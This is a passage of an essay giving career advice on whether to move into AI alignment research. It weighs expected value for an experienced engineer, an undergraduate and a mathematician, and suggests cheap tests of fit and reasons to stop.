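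The argument works if success would be much more valuable than the alternative. Suppose someone thinks that a year of alignment research does ten times as much good as a year in their present job. If the post would otherwise stay empty, each year in it does as much extra good as nine years in their present job. With *h* at 0.1, six months of full-time preparation is then worthwhile if the chance of success is above about 0.6%. If the person who would otherwise be hired would do 80% as well, the gain is only 0.2 × 10 − 1, or one year's worth, and the chance has to be above 5%. If, with the same replacement, alignment research is only five times as valuable as the present job, the gain is zero, so even a guaranteed offer wouldn't justify the move.

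*Advice to pivot into AI safety is likely miscalibrated* similarly concludes that candidates for popular jobs need to be enough better than the competition to justify what they give up. Attempting a career change that will probably fail can still be rational, especially for someone who highly values having a direct impact. But the success rate that is best for individuals differs from the one that is best for the field, and nobody has published the data needed to tell whether current advice suits either. With eight trainees per job and six months of training each, filling one job takes four years of people's time. That time is well spent if the competition finds a much better researcher, or if the other seven use their skills elsewhere.

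Even if it is sound to start with the most valuable option, that option might not be alignment research. One person who had urged most early-career people in effective altruism to try alignment research later kept the same method but changed the advice. By May 2023, they thought governance looked more tractable and alignment research less so, and they recommended trying governance first unless one had exceptional research talent.

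Timelines matter less when deciding whether to try alignment or interpretability research than when deciding whether to do a PhD, because a few weeks of evening work is a small commitment whether AI arrives in 2028 or 2045. The case for trying the research is therefore much stronger than the case for committing years to it.

### How the answer differs for three people

**An experienced machine-learning engineer** has the strongest case for starting now. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research*, strong software engineers can apply for empirical roles immediately, even without a background in machine learning. An engineer who needs only six months to prepare can expect 4.5 useful years with *h* at 0.2, and a five-year PhD would have to be exceptional to improve on that. *Why you shouldn't do a PhD* adds that good work matters more than credentials in the field, and that the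 people leading the interpretability teams at Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree. But 80,000 Hours says the vast majority of research leads have PhDs. An engineer who wants to lead research could first try to move up from a supporting role.

An engineer also has the most to give up, since their current job may already do some good or pay for large donations. They can limit the risk by applying for jobs before resigning. If they can supervise others, they may contribute more than their own research, because many organisations lack supervisors.

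**A first-year undergraduate** should usually stay at university. Finishing a degree and then a short programme might take four years. With *h* at 0.2, human research has a 45% chance of still having value by then, so for staying to be worthwhile, the degree has to make the student about twice as useful as leaving now and training for six months would. A better chance of getting a post counts towards this. If the degree raises that chance from 2% to 10%, it multiplies the student's expected contribution by five, even if their research is no better. This would be enough even with *h* at 0.35.

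A quantitative degree also leads to other careers if alignment research done by humans loses its value. The student can take courses in machine learning, do small projects in the holidays, and reconsider each year. They can decide whether to do a PhD once they have tried research and AI's progress is clearer.

**A mathematician** who already has a PhD has done the slow part of the training, but the jobs that suit them best are scarce. 80,000 Hours thinks a very strong mathematical background is a good sign that someone would suit theoretical alignment research, which has fewer jobs than empirical work, and most of those jobs are probably in universities. So *p* may be low even though *t* is short. The Alignment Research Center, one of the few organisations that hired people for this work, said in 2023 that it would consider applicants with no research experience. It looked for creativity,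 experience with proofs or algorithms, broad mathematical knowledge, and a lot of prior thought about alignment.

The value of *h* depends on which part of the work the mathematician does. A computer can check a formal proof, so proving theorems resembles the scored problems that AI agents already do well on. Deciding what to prove, such as which definition of "honest" matters, is harder to automate. A mathematician who mainly enjoys proofs should be wary of spending years on this route. One who likes making vague problems precise has a better reason to try it. That mathematician could also spend a few months learning to run experiments, which would open up many more jobs.

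*You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* recommends that people without a PhD apply for one, even if it isn't their first choice. Many people finish a training programme without a job, and a PhD can be a good place to develop a plan. Admissions run once a year, so missing this winter's deadlines usually means waiting until autumn 2028 to start. Students can leave early if something better comes up.

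### Cheap tests and when to stop

A newcomer can test most of this before giving up a job or a degree. These tests come mostly from advice by 80,000 Hours and people in the field, but the reasons for stopping are a matter of judgement:

| Test | Time | Reason to stop or try another route |
|---|---|---|
| Try to solve an open theoretical problem, such as how to get a model to report what it knows | 6 hours | These are among the worst hours of the week |
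| Read about one theoretical topic, then try to come up with new ideas on it | 20 to 200 hours | None of the ideas survives criticism from someone who knows the topic |
| Do several small interpretability projects | 2 to 4 weeks | After several attempts, the person still can't say how a result might be wrong |
| Reproduce a machine-learning paper | A few hundred hours | The results don't match and the person has no idea how to find out why |

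Google DeepMind once suggested reproducing a typical paper as a rough test for research engineers. Coding agents have since made it much easier to produce working code, so a reproduction is now a better test of whether someone notices when the code does the wrong thing. 80,000 Hours recommends getting feedback on the choice of paper before spending more than about 100 hours reproducing it.

Someone who is miserable throughout should stop, because research careers involve a lot of unstructured work. But boredom in the first week is only weak evidence of a poor fit, because people often start to enjoy a subject only once they are good at it.

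Rejections are weaker evidence than they feel. Suppose a promising applicant has a 20% chance of getting into any one programme, and an unpromising applicant has a 3% chance. Someone who starts with even odds of being promising still has a 45% chance of being promising after one rejection, and a 28% chance after five. The 28% figure is too low if the same badly written application caused all five rejections. Failing several work tests, or getting the same criticism from several researchers, is a better reason to stop.

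Someone who gets no offers can still return to alignment later. Todd suggests spending a year or two learning a useful skill in another field, such as at a startup or in government, and then reassessing. With *h* at 0.2, a two-year detour reduces the expected value of the research career by a third, so the skill should make an offer much more likely. Others can help from their current jobs, for example by donating. Todd said METR had about 30 excellent project ideas but enough staff for only one or two in the next quarter, and thought donations could help it hire people and buy computing power.
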